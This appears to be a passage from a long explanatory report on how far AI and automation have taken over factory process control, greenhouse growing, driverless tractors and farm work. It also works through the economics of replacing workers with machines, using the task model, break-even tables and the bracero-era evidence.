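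Getting the program to work took a lot of human effort. The team had to write down 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Building managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to state every rule in advance, and some of their rules combined to leave no permitted action. Old records were also less useful than the team had hoped. The rule-based controller had made the same choices so consistently that a model trained on its data often predicted energy use from the conditions alone, which made it useless for choosing a setting even though its predictions could look accurate.

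*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also notes that the program returns control to the old rules when it finds no safe action. The trials therefore show that reinforcement learning can beat a well-tuned conventional controller for a season, but not what happens if the owner removes that controller.

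### From control to scheduling

Luo and colleagues left the order in which the chillers switch on and off out of the trial because it could change only every few weeks, and a program that controlled it would have had to predict weeks ahead. The program took over process control but not this part of the scheduling.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the ETA Research Factory in Germany. A program decides when to run two gas-fired units that make heat and electricity, when to run a boiler, and when to fill or empty a heat store. The two units are most valuable when electricity is expensive, so a good schedule would run them then and store the heat for later.

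The program first learned on a simulator calibrated with measurements from the factory. The table compares it with the existing rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and three real days.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | AI, simulated | Rules, real | AI, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
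| Energy efficiency (percent) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The program cut costs by 18 percent in simulation, but in the real factory costs were almost 4 percent higher than under the rules. Three days is a short test, and the heat stores started at different temperatures in the two real runs, so chance could explain a cost difference of that size. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss, since it was three times as large as under the rules.

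Over two days, the simulator's totals for electricity and gas came within 6 percent of the measured ones. That accuracy was evidently not enough to guarantee that a policy learned on the simulator would work as well on the real equipment.

The program also failed at the scheduling itself, both in simulation and in reality. It left one of the two gas-fired units off and kept switching the heat store between filling and emptying, without taking advantage of changes in the electricity price. Lademann and colleagues blame missing forecasts, the weights in the reward, and a discount factor that was too low. These are flaws in how the researchers set up the problem, and fixing them might improve the results considerably.

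A program trained on a simulator succeeded in Yokkaichi and one in Germany disappointed, partly because the Yokkaichi program had a narrower job and operators tried out its suggestions before it controlled the valves. Selective publication probably plays a part too, because a vendor has little reason to announce a failed trial, whereas university researchers can publish one. Lademann and colleagues found very few studies that had tried reinforcement learning on real industrial energy systems, so the successes that companies announce may not be typical.

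### Which layers AI runs, and Samsung's plan

AI now makes routine process-control decisions without human approval in Yokkaichi and Fadhili, as it did during the cooling trials. In Yokkaichi and at the two cooling sites, an older control system was ready to take over. Elsewhere in process control, AI only advises. Yokogawa lists a version of its technology that suggests set values to operators, much as the Yokkaichi program did before engineers connected it to the valves.

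None of these systems decides which product to make next, how much to make this month or whether to build another line. The system in the German trial came closest, but it scheduled heat, in a research factory with no customers' orders to fill. A test of whether AI can replace a plant's scheduler would have to compare the two on the same orders, counting late deliveries, changeovers and stock. Preferably, someone who does not sell the software would run it. Even the process-control trials in Yokkaichi, Fadhili and the cooling plants lacked that independence.

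Samsung plans to have AI run its factories by 2030, a target well beyond anything these trials have tested. If "run" includes scheduling and production planning, AI would have to handle late deliveries, broken machines and changed orders as well as temperatures and flows.

### Five million robots

Physical work is far more automated than planning, but mostly by machines that need no AI. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that a record 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, up 9 percent in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, and the federation, an industry body, expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

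China installed 354,000 industrial robots, or 59 percent of the world total. The United States came second with almost 38,500, ahead of Japan with about 36,200, while installations in Germany fell by 8 percent to fewer than 25,000. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) breaks down the Chinese figure by industry. Electronics factories installed 96,400 robots, carmakers 78,900, and the metal and machinery industry 78,700. Together, these industries accounted for 72 percent of the country's total.

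These figures include robots with and without AI. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts any "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". An arm that has welded the same seam for ten years qualifies, and so does one that uses a camera and a learned model to pick parts out of a bin. The federation's headline totals do not separate the two. The Robot Report's *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (2026) reports the federation's view that robots that use AI to work independently are becoming more common, which implies that they are not yet the norm. Most of the 5 million robots probably repeat fixed routines.

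Even the most automated countries employ many people in manufacturing. South Korea has the highest robot density in the world, with 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or more than nine employees per robot. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or about 66 employees per robot. These are national averages, so a single production line may well run for hours with nobody beside it.

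### Humanoids

A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape and is meant to work in places designed for people. It appeals to factory owners because it might be able to use existing tools, doors and workbenches, and move from one job to another. A welding arm can't do that, but it can repeat its one job quickly, thousands of times.

So far, few factories have bought humanoids. *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the federation's count of about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Factories installed more than 80 times as many conventional industrial robots that year. Many of the humanoids did no productive work, because research institutions bought them or companies used them to collect training data for AI models. Carmakers, among the most important early customers, ran pilots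 in their plants with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots.

Factory managers need to know how fast and how reliably a humanoid robot works, which sales figures do not show. If an assembly line turns out a car body every 60 seconds, a robot that takes 90 seconds for its step will slow the line unless the factory buys a second one. If the step takes 20 movements and the robot fails at one movement in a thousand, it will interrupt the line about once every 50 minutes. A failure rate that looks tiny in a demonstration video could therefore require a technician's attention throughout the day.

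Humanoid makers have yet to show that their robots can meet such demands. ProcessOnline's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* lists proof of humanoids' reliability and efficiency among the trends that the International Federation of Robotics expected for 2026. The Bulgarian-language article *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* reports that Boston Dynamics has not yet deployed its humanoid, Atlas, on a large scale. It also reports that Elon Musk expects Optimus to be among Tesla's hardest products to mass-produce, because almost all its parts are new and have no supply chain.

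Investors are paying more attention to humanoids than sales so far justify. *Five million robots now work in factories* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Chinese regulators have slowed a rush of stock-market listings by humanoid makers. Bank of America's research arm estimates that manufacturers will ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. The 2026 estimate is about 13 times the federation's count for 2025, but the two figures may not cover the same machines because the federation leaves out consumer and military models. Even if the estimate is right, a shipped robot may spend its first year collecting data in a laboratory.

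## What AI has done on farms

A Dutch greenhouse competition has pitted AI against a human planner for a full production cycle, which none of the factory trials did. In the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, which Wageningen's agricultural university holds in its research greenhouses in Bleiswijk, teams of programmers and crop scientists write software that grows a crop remotely. Each team controls one compartment of 96 square metres, with the same kinds of heating, lamps, vents and watering as a commercial greenhouse.

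The work covers both process control and planning. Every five minutes the software can send new set values for temperature, light, humidity and carbon dioxide to an ordinary process computer, which operates the equipment. The software or the team behind it also decides, over weeks, how closely to space the plants and when to end the crop.

### Four crops under glass

In the first two editions of the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, experienced Dutch growers ran a sixth compartment by hand for comparison. *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) reports the cucumber results, and *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) reports the tomato results. The lettuce result comes from Wageningen University & Research's *Familiar face leads 'Team Koala' to win the Autonomous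 Greenhouse Challenge*, and the latest result comes from *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Crop and year | Length | Score | Best AI team | Growers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber, 2018 | Almost four months | Net profit 50 percent, the AI itself 30, sustainability 20 | €24.78 per m² | €21.18 per m² |
| Cherry tomato, 2019–20 | Five and a half months | Net profit | €6.86 per m² | €3.10 per m² |
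| Lettuce, 2022 | Up to six and a half weeks | Net profit, minus charges for changing the software | €5.93 per m² | No figure in the announcement |
| Dwarf tomato, 2024 | 70 to 80 days | Net profit per day, with bonuses and penalties | €0.34 per m² a day | Did not take part |

The profits were calculated with different costs in each edition, so they are comparable only within a row. The calculations for the first two editions left out the cost of the greenhouse itself, which makes the cucumber profits look much better than a commercial grower's.

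Only one of the five cucumber teams, Sonoma, beat the growers. Its software ran the lamps as much as possible and adjusted temperature and carbon dioxide to suit. The growers started with less light because they believed this would prepare the plants for autumn. When Hemming and colleagues re-ran the season in a simulator, the growers' compartment earned more with Sonoma's lighting. Much of Sonoma's lead therefore seems to have come from its lighting strategy, which was profitable because electricity was cheap. Growers can copy that strategy without AI. Sonoma's team had also written its own expertise into the program by hand, and the program did not keep learning during the season.

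Another team, deep_greens, had trouble with the connection to its software in October, and for several days its plants got far too little water. The team lost much of its harvest as a result. Its income was €31.88 per square metre, compared with €43.94 for the growers.

All five tomato teams made more profit than the growers, but three of them did so by less than 50 cents per square metre, and one of those by only nine cents. Each team had a single compartment, so margins that small could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the two best teams, which made at least twice the growers' profit. The stated profits are well below the published income minus costs, which comes to €11.15 for the winner and €6.18 for the growers, but the growers come last on either calculation.

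The growers picked about as many tomatoes as the best teams, but their profit was lower because they used the most heat and their fruit was less sweet, which reduced its price. They also doubled the number of stems shortly before the end, which added to their labour costs because the rules charged for labour by the stem. A contest over one season may undervalue some of what growers know. In the cucumber study, Hemming and colleagues suggest that growers may keep fewer fruits on the plant than would be best, as insurance against dull weather. That precaution has a drawback every year but helps only in some. Hemming and colleagues also found that all the tomato teams kept people involved in the decisions.

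The organisers then tested whether software could run a greenhouse without its developers intervening. *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues, 2023) describes a practice crop followed by the real one. Once the second crop was in the greenhouse, teams needed permission to repair their programs and had to pay for it. The winner, Koala, did so once. Its captain, Kenneth Tran, had also led Sonoma, but he won with Koala by taking the opposite approach to light. HortiDaily's *Focus on crop temperature brings victory to Koala in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* reports that the team used no LED lamps and credits its profit to savings on heat and carbon dioxide.

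In 2024 the organisers locked the teams out after the first two weeks. All six algorithms, one of them the organisers' own, ran for over two months without a software crash, and all made a profit. But Maree and colleagues calculate that all six harvested five to eleven days too late, and that the winner, IDEAS, would have made about 17 percent more profit with an earlier harvest. Timing is hard to judge from a camera above the plants, which shows little of the fruit underneath. Waiting may also have been a sensible precaution, since the scoring penalised an early harvest more than a late one.

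People stepped in three times. In one case, a program that based its watering on a scale under some of the pots had the wrong number of pots for the scale and stopped watering. In the other two, teams overrode their software's harvest date, one because its camera did not capture reds accurately and the other because it feared whitefly damage.

IDEAS won mainly by keeping its pots close together until late in the season. By then the plants had grown into one another, which made them difficult for staff to move. This did not reduce the winner's profit because the objective did not account for labour. It also did not account for the thin stems and yellow leaves that might bother a commercial buyer.

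People did the physical work in all four editions. Greenhouse staff pruned, measured and picked the cucumbers and tomatoes. They set the watering and nutrients for the lettuce, and experts checked it for pests every week. In 2024 an algorithm could send a request for more space between the pots, but people had to move them. People also picked the fruit, checked the plants for pests and maintained the equipment. Wageningen University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* announces a fifth edition for 2026.

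### A driverless planting season in Kentucky

In outdoor farm work, AI has advanced furthest in driving. Quint Pottinger, who grows maize and soybeans near New Haven, Kentucky, planted his 2026 crop with a driverless tractor. Morgan (2026) reports in *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* that Pottinger's reasons were financial. Three years of drought had already made the family cut back on fertiliser, employees and equipment, and after talking with his lender, he had to choose between cutting costs further and giving up farming.

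No-Till Farmer's *No-Tiller Plants 100% of His Corn Autonomously* describes a farmer who replaced two big tractors and planters with a small tractor, an eight-row planter and a kit from the company Sabanto that makes an ordinary tractor driverless. He spent about $200,000 in total, according to Strip-Till Farmer's *Autonomy Takes the Wheel*. Whether that is cheaper than paying a driver depends on wages, hours and what the old machines were worth.

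*Innovative Farmer Plants Entire Crop Autonomously*, in Precision Farming Dealer, describes a farmer who planted his entire crop with a self-driving tractor. His day started at about 5:30 a.m. with a text message that woke the tractor's computer. By six he had checked the cameras and started the tractor, which planted until around midnight. On a screen he could see whether the seeds were going in at the right depth, touching the soil properly and dropping one at a time. The equipment automated the driving, but not the choice of crop, variety or starting day.

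*Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (Miller, 2026) reports that, before the season, Pottinger expected to plant his 2,000 acres (about 800 hectares) in 19 days instead of the usual 23. His two old planters together sowed 32 rows at a time, and the new one sows eight. Even if the new planter ran from six until midnight on all 19 days, the old pair, driven at the same speed, could have done the same work in less than four hours a day over 23 days. The large machines must have stood idle for much of the planting season because the soil was too wet or no one was available to drive them. Running a small tractor for 18 hours a day can make up for its size when the delays come from a shortage of drivers, but not when they come from rain.

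Reports differ on whether this was a first for the state, the country or the world. Morgan calls Pottinger the first American farmer to plant his whole crop autonomously, while Strip-Till Farmer, citing the Kentucky Department of Agriculture, calls him the first in the state and says he joined fewer than 50 farms nationwide. In No-Till Farmer's *Autonomy Takes the Wheel*, Pottinger claims that no farm anywhere had done it before except as part of a research or company project. Sabanto was already planting soybeans in Iowa and Illinois with driverless tractors in 2020, according to Ohio State University's *Autonomous Planting Revs Up* (2020). The Kentucky planting was an advance because a farmer bought the equipment and ran it himself.

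Much of this account comes from what Pottinger told the farming press, though PBS also covered it in *Driverless Tractor Helps Kentucky Farmer Boost Efficiency*. It was too early to judge the planting by its yield, because in late September he was still harvesting the crop, with a person driving the combine.

### How a driverless tractor detects obstacles

A driverless tractor has to track its position and detect what is in front of it. Satellite receivers provide the position. Pottinger's system also relies on a mobile signal to stay within a centimetre of its line, with satellite internet as a backup. Positioning does not detect obstacles such as a deer or a trailer parked in the field the day before.

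The tractor has cameras covering every direction, according to TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, written by a manager at the machinery maker John Deere. A neural network, a machine-learning program loosely modelled on connected brain cells, classifies what appears in the images and determines within a fraction of a second whether the ground ahead is safe to drive over. The system notifies the farmer if it detects an obstacle, a fault in the machine or a problem with the quality of the work, and the farmer can look at live video before responding.

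Some suppliers also provide the supervisor. Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit* describes one such service. If a tractor fitted with the kit stops for a coyote or an irrigation pipe, staff at a remote centre deal with it while the farmer does other work.

A driverless tractor has to tell an animal from an object blowing across the field, and dust and rain make this harder. If engineers make the program more cautious, the tractor will hit fewer animals but stop more often for things like plastic bags. If each tractor stopped once an hour and a person needed five minutes to clear each stop, one supervisor could look after at most 12 tractors, and fewer in practice because stops will sometimes coincide. At six stops an hour, the limit would be two tractors, and a farmer with only one would spend half the day answering alerts.

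### Spraying and weeding

Deere's See & Spray uses cameras to distinguish weeds from crop plants as the machine passes, and opens its nozzles only where it finds weeds. A conventional sprayer covers the whole field with herbicide. Deere's chief executive wrote in a post, cited in TechTarget's *AI and robotics yield bumper crops down on the farm*, that farmers used the system on five million acres in 2025 and saved almost half the herbicide and close to 31 million gallons of spray mix. A customer in Colorado told TechTarget that his farm sprayed 42 percent less than the year before.

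These are the claims of a manufacturer and a satisfied customer. The savings depend on how weedy the fields are, since a badly infested field needs nearly as much spray as before. A comparison with last year also mixes the effect of the machine with that of the weather. A fair trial would spray neighbouring strips of the same field in both ways, then compare the herbicide used, the harvest weight and the number of surviving weeds, which can set seed and make next year's problem worse. An independent agronomist would be the best person to run it.

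Targeted spraying saves chemicals but by itself hardly any labour, because the sprayer still has to cross the same ground. Laser weeding replaces more work. Carbon Robotics sells a 20-foot-wide machine that a tractor pulls through vegetable fields while its cameras find weeds and its lasers burn them. An onion grower in California told TechTarget that he used to need chemicals and a lot of hand labour, and that the machine saves him $500 to $1,000 an acre. Carbon Robotics says the machine covers up to six acres an hour, while Deere claims up to 160 for its sprayer, so laser weeding suits onions and lettuce better than thousands of acres of wheat.

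### Picking, animals and repairs

Fruit is hard to pick by machine because no two plants are alike. A robot has to find a ripe tomato behind moving leaves, reach it without breaking the stem and pull it off without bruising it. Mondaq's *From The Factory Floor To The Greenhouse* (2026) adds that the shadows keep changing. Workers in the cherry tomato trial picked about five times every two weeks, leaving the unripe fruit each time. However, TechTarget mentions flying robots that harvest apples and apricots.

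Growers can also change the crop to suit the machine. Wageningen chose dwarf tomatoes for its 2024 trial partly because they grow to the same height and need only one harvest, which makes them suitable for robots. Lettuce growers have already gone further, using conveyor belts to carry the plants through the greenhouse and a machine to cut them at the end. Maree and colleagues consider almost unmanned lettuce production commercially ready. Growers of strawberries or peaches may have to wait for better robots, or for breeders to produce a plant that a simple robot can handle.

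AI is better at monitoring livestock than at caring for them. A system called CattleEye films each cow as she leaves the milking parlour, recognises her by her shape and coat, and scores how she walks. This lets a farmer treat lameness early, but someone still has to catch the cow and trim her hoof. Onel and colleagues counted 208 American AI patents in animal production between 2013 and 2023, and 4,756 in crops. They suggest that animals may be too variable for AI, or that older technology is good enough. A simpler explanation may be that inventors patent less of everything for animals, since AI made up about 30 percent of the animal patents in their data and 27 percent of the crop patents.

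Repairs are hard to automate for some of the same reasons as fruit picking, and they give AI less repetition to learn from. A sensor can detect that a bearing is overheating, but a person has to get to the machine, clean off the mud, work out the cause and replace a part that may have rusted in place. Driverless machines also add sensors and computers that can break. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* says that farmers and dealers may need extra training to maintain them.

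### What slows adoption, and for how long

FarmingUK's article summarises an industry report from Hexagon, which sells positioning technology for farm machines. Price is a major concern. Poor mobile coverage is another, because a tractor will stop when it loses signal unless it can process its images on board and continue safely offline. The report also discusses regulation, which can determine whether a farmer may leave the field while the tractor works.

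Autonomous tractors save less labour on small fields, even when everything works. A tractor that covers four hectares an hour needs 25 hours for a 100-hectare field, and its owner can leave it alone for most of that time. It finishes a two-hectare field in half an hour, and then somebody has to take it to the next one. The Hexagon report predicts that hybrid machines, which a farmer drives to the field and then switches to autonomous work, will come first.

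Contributors to the report disagree about the pace. Bernardo de Castro, a vice-president at Hexagon, believes that mostly autonomous machinery could begin to appear in dealerships within five to ten years. James Szabo suggests that fully autonomous farms could be several decades away. Both could be right, because de Castro is talking about machines on sale and Szabo about whole farms without workers. Pottinger told Precision Farming Dealer that everybody seemed to think autonomous planting was five to ten years off, but that all the pieces were already available. His season supports the faster forecast for planting in large, open fields, but it provides little evidence about jobs such as trimming hooves or repairing a gearbox.

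Deere plans a fully autonomous production cycle for maize and soybeans by 2030, according to TechTarget. That would have to include the harvest, which Pottinger still leaves to a driver. Even with a complete set of driverless machines, the farmer would still have to choose crops, sell grain and decide what to do after a wet spring.

No farmer or company in these accounts claims that an AI agent has managed a commercial field through a whole season. Sensors and heating make the job easier in greenhouses. But in January 2025 Silke Hemming, project leader of the Wageningen competition, said in Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025) that no grower had yet fully automated a crop from start to harvest, although some already used autonomous temperature control. The latest AI agents came out after she said this, and a grower may have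 tried it since without publishing the result.

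## When it pays to replace a worker with a machine

Driverless tractors can already plant maize, but on most grain farms it is still cheaper to employ a driver. Purdue University (2026) modelled a maize and soybean farm and found that driverless machinery generally could not yet compete on cost with conventional equipment. The driverless machines cost more to buy and came with recurring fees, so whether they saved money depended mostly on what the farm paid for labour.

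A kit that drives the tractor without the farmer substitutes for her labour. A forecast that helps her choose when to start planting assists her, because she still makes the decision. Economists call an input a complement when it makes another input, here her judgement, more valuable. Onel and colleagues expect robot harvesters and milking machines to substitute for manual work, and decision software mostly to assist. They add that the software could also reduce the need for people who interpret data or handle routine logistics.

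Substitution doesn't always put someone out of work. U.S. Sugar says it is retraining its tractor drivers for other roles. CBS News' *Automation in agriculture offers solutions for farmers* describes a grower with five acres in Florida who installed automatic irrigation because it was cheaper than adding to his workforce of two. He dismissed nobody, but he might have hired another worker without it. Jobs also disappear for reasons other than substitution. Quint Pottinger in Kentucky had cut back on employees because of drought before he bought his driverless equipment.

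### The cost rule

Economists usually analyse the decision to replace a worker with a machine using the task model. Joseph Zeira published a forerunner in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the version that many researchers now use. In the model, production consists of a range of tasks, and a producer can assign each one to labour or capital. The producer assigns a task to a machine when the machine's cost per unit of output falls below the worker's, which is the hourly wage divided by hourly output.

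Suppose a packer earns $20 an hour and fills 40 crates, which comes to 50 cents a crate. A packing machine costs $30 an hour to own and run and fills 50 crates, or 60 cents each, so the farm keeps the packer. If the wage rises to $25, the packer's cost rises to 62.5 cents a crate and the machine becomes cheaper. The machine would also be cheaper at the old wage if engineers got it to fill 65 crates an hour, at about 46 cents each.

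*There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) expresses the same rule in symbols. A task goes to capital when

δP ÷ Aₖ < W ÷ Aₗ

Here P is the price of the machine, δ is the share of the machine that wears out each period, W is the wage, and Aₖ and Aₗ are the output of one machine and one worker in that period. This version leaves out interest, which matters for an expensive machine that lasts for years.

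The model then ranks tasks, starting with those at which machines do best relative to people. Automation stops at the first task that machines either can't do or can do only at a higher cost than a worker. If cost is the limit, a rise in wages leads to more automation, but if technology is the limit, it has no effect until someone invents a better machine. For example, a farmer might buy a driverless tractor if a shortage of drivers raises their wages, but a shortage of mechanics won't lead to a robot repairing a rusted gearbox, because no robot can do that job.

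It usually pays to automate some parts of a job but not others, as with a driver whose tractor steers itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that which activities within a profession are worth automating depends on how easily each can be measured.

### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution measures how far producers shift from one input to another when relative prices change. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs divided by the percentage change in their relative price. If wages rise by 10 percent and the cost of machines stays the same, a farm with an elasticity of 2 will use about 21 percent more machine hours for each hour of labour, while a farm with an elasticity of 0.2 will use about 2 percent more.

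The elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is high for driving in large, open fields, where a driverless kit does nearly the same work as a driver. It is low for picking soft fruit, because a grower who can't find pickers has few machines to use instead. Within a single task, the task model assumes the extreme case, in which the farm switches completely to the machine as soon as it is cheaper.

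Economists also measure the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Extra weeding can't make up for strawberries that nobody picks, so the elasticity between weeding and picking is close to zero. If a laser weeder halves the cost of weeding, the farm will spend less on weeding, and picking will become the bottleneck, the task that limits output when the others have become fast or cheap. The main model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) gives every task an equal share of spending, which implies an elasticity of one. Under that assumption, the farm would buy twice as much weeding at half the price. This keeps the mathematics simple but fits a strawberry farm badly. An appendix allows for other values.

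### A driverless tractor in numbers

An invented example shows how the cost rule works for a machine that lasts several years. A driver costs a farm $25 an hour, including taxes and benefits. A driverless kit costs $60,000, lasts eight years and requires $3,000 a year in fees. Someone still has to supervise it for 10 percent of the hours it runs, also at $25 an hour.

Dividing $60,000 by eight gives $7,500 a year, but the farmer has to borrow the money or give up what it could earn elsewhere. At 8 percent interest, the equal yearly payment that pays off the kit in eight years is

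60,000 × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻⁸) ≈ 10,440

Including the fees, the kit has a fixed cost of $13,440 a year. Each hour of driverless work saves $25 in wages and costs $2.50 in supervision, for a net saving of $22.50. The farm therefore breaks even at just under 600 hours of driverless work a year (13,440 ÷ 22.50).

| Hours a year | Driver | Kit and supervision | Result of buying the kit | Kit's cost per hour |
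|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $7,500 | $14,190 | Loses $6,690 | $47.30 |
| 600 | $15,000 | $14,940 | Saves $60 | $24.90 |
| 1,000 | $25,000 | $15,940 | Saves $9,060 | $15.94 |

A driver costs $25 an hour however long she works, but the kit that replaces her costs less per hour the more it is used. This is why large farms adopt first. If a tractor covers four hectares an hour and every field needs four passes a year, each hectare takes one hour of driving a year. A family with 300 hectares would lose almost $6,700 a year on the kit, while a neighbour with 1,000 hectares would save about $9,000. The family could instead hire a contractor who uses one kit on several farms, as long as the farms don't all need it in the same dry week.

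U.S. Sugar is far above any such threshold. According to Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026), the company farms 255,000 acres (about 103,000 hectares) in Florida. It runs five driverless tractors around the clock, and one operator oversees several of them from a central station. Even if a tractor worked only half the hours in a year, the kit's fixed cost would be about $3 an hour at the example's prices. The company tested the system for 18 months and plans to extend it to all its land over the next decade. It has published expected benefits but no measured savings.

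Actual prices can be less favourable than the invented ones. Farmers Weekly's *£50k Sabanto Steward kit gets Fendt 700s working autonomously* prices the kit at $65,000 including installation, plus $10,000 a year. At those prices, with the other assumptions unchanged, the break-even point rises to about 950 hours. The annual fee includes satellite guidance, so a farmer who already pays for guidance would break even sooner. Even so, the high threshold fits Purdue's finding that driverless machines generally don't pay yet on grain farms.

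### What moves the break-even point

The next table returns to the $60,000 kit and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Break-even hours a year |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| Driver costs $15 an hour | 1,000 |
| Driver costs $40 an hour | 370 |
| Interest at 4 percent | 530 |
| Interest at 12 percent | 670 |
| Kit lasts four years | 940 |
| Supervision takes half the hours | 1,080 |
| Another $20,000 for set-up | 750 |

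Whether a machine pays for itself depends heavily on labour costs, which is one reason to expect driverless tractors in Kentucky before Malawi. Interest matters less, at least for a machine that lasts eight years. The machine's lifespan matters more than interest, but a farmer can't be sure of it when she buys, because the supplier may stop updating the software long before the hardware wears out.

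An unreliable machine needs more supervision. If a tractor stops so often that its alerts take up half of somebody's day, the break-even point nearly doubles. Mistakes that damage the crop would raise it further. A farm also has to pay for integration, such as mapping fields, adapting old implements and training staff, before the machine is useful. Suppliers are trying to reduce these costs. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes a kit from the machinery maker Agco that can plan and carry out a simple field task from a map with little human input.

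*Some Simple Economics of AGI* separates the cost of having a machine do a task from the cost of checking the result, which grows with the delay before the outcome is known. Supervising a tractor is fairly cheap because a crooked row is visible within minutes, but planning is harder to supervise. A program might draw up a cropping plan for a few dollars' worth of computing, yet someone with long experience of those fields would still have to judge it, months before the harvest could show whether she was right. Cheaper computing doesn't give her more time, so it may do little to reduce the total cost of automated planning.

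Good planning can make a machine pay when it would otherwise lose money. Suppose a farm has 500 hours of suitable work a year for the kit and loses about $2,200 a year by using it. If a planning program staggers the sowing dates so that the kit can take over another 200 hours from a paid driver, the farm instead saves about $2,300 a year. The extra hours save money only if they replace driving the farm would otherwise have paid for.

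Pottinger reorganised his farm more drastically, replacing his two large tractors and planters with one small set. According to Precision Farming Dealer, he had too much money tied up in machines that lost value every year. A rough calculation suggests that this mattered more than wages. The two old tractors needed at most about 86 hours to plant the same area. At $25 an hour, paying their two drivers would cost less than $4,300, and supervising the new tractor for 18 hours a day over 19 days would offset about $850 of that saving.

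At Farmers Weekly's price, the kit costs about $21,300 a year, which is about $18,000 more than it saves in planting wages. If machinery costs its owner 16 percent of its value each year, half in interest and half in depreciation, Pottinger would have to own roughly $110,000 less of other machinery to cover the gap. He may have used the tractor for other jobs, which would lower that figure. A calculation that compared one driver with one kit and assumed no changes to the rest of the farm would have missed most of his reason for buying it.

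### When American farms lost half a million workers

The bracero programme brought Mexican workers to the United States for seasonal farm jobs. The American government ended it after the 1964 season, hoping that farms would hire more Americans and pay them better. This was a test of how producers respond when labour suddenly becomes scarce. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) found that excluding almost half a million workers had no detectable effect on the wages or employment of the farm workers who remained.

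They compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had employed few or none, before and after the change. Wages did not rise most where the most workers left, although they should have if farms had kept producing the same crops in the same way. Unauthorised workers don't seem to have taken the braceros' place either, because arrests by the US Border Patrol barely rose in the next few years.

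Growers' response to the end of the bracero programme depended on whether they could buy a machine. Tomato harvesters had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the amount one worker could harvest, but few growers had bought one while they could hire braceros. California's growers adopted them rapidly once the programme ended. In Ohio, where the exclusion of braceros hardly affected farms, there was no comparable jump in adoption. Cotton and sugar beet growers in the affected states also mechanised faster. Production of tomatoes and cotton fell only slightly and briefly.

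Growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and several other crops had no comparable machine to buy. The researchers found large and lasting declines in the production of these crops relative to less affected states. In their earlier working paper, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) said that adopting less labour-intensive technology and changing the mix of crops were both important reasons why wages had not risen.

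The task model predicts this pattern. Cost was the only barrier to using the tomato machine, so growers adopted it when they lost cheap labour. Lettuce growers had no workable machine, so they produced less. Neither group had to raise wages much to stay in business. Failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that it was zero, and the estimates cover only seasonal farm work in one country. But the comparison between states is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after account of one farm. It also suggests that today's labour shortages will speed up automation mainly in jobs for which a workable machine is already on the market, such as driving in open fields.

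### How much visual work was worth automating

A tomato grower could buy a finished harvester, but a company that wants AI to inspect its own products may also have to pay for much of the development, which makes scale even more important. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines computer vision, which is software that interprets images. It estimates how much of the work such software could do was worth automating in American businesses outside farming, based mainly on wages and computing prices from 2022 and 2023.

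The researchers identified 414 visual tasks, such as checking products for defects, and asked people familiar with the work how much accuracy each task required. They then estimated the five-year cost of a system with that accuracy and compared it with workers' pay for the time they spent on the task. Their standard project cost $1,765,000 to set up and about $243,000 a year to maintain, excluding data and computing.

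About 36 percent of jobs included at least one task that computer vision might do, but only 8 percent included one that the employer would save money by automating. Visual tasks accounted for 1.6 percent of all pay in these businesses. The tasks worth automating made up 23 percent of that, or about 0.4 percent of all pay.

The study's example of a small bakery shows why the share was so low. Five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients, which costs the bakery about $14,000 a year. Even the cheapest system the researchers considered, with free data and computing, would have cost almost $123,000 a year to maintain. The bakery also might not save the $14,000, because checking ingredients is only a small part of each baker's job. It would have to use the freed time for something else or cut everyone's hours.

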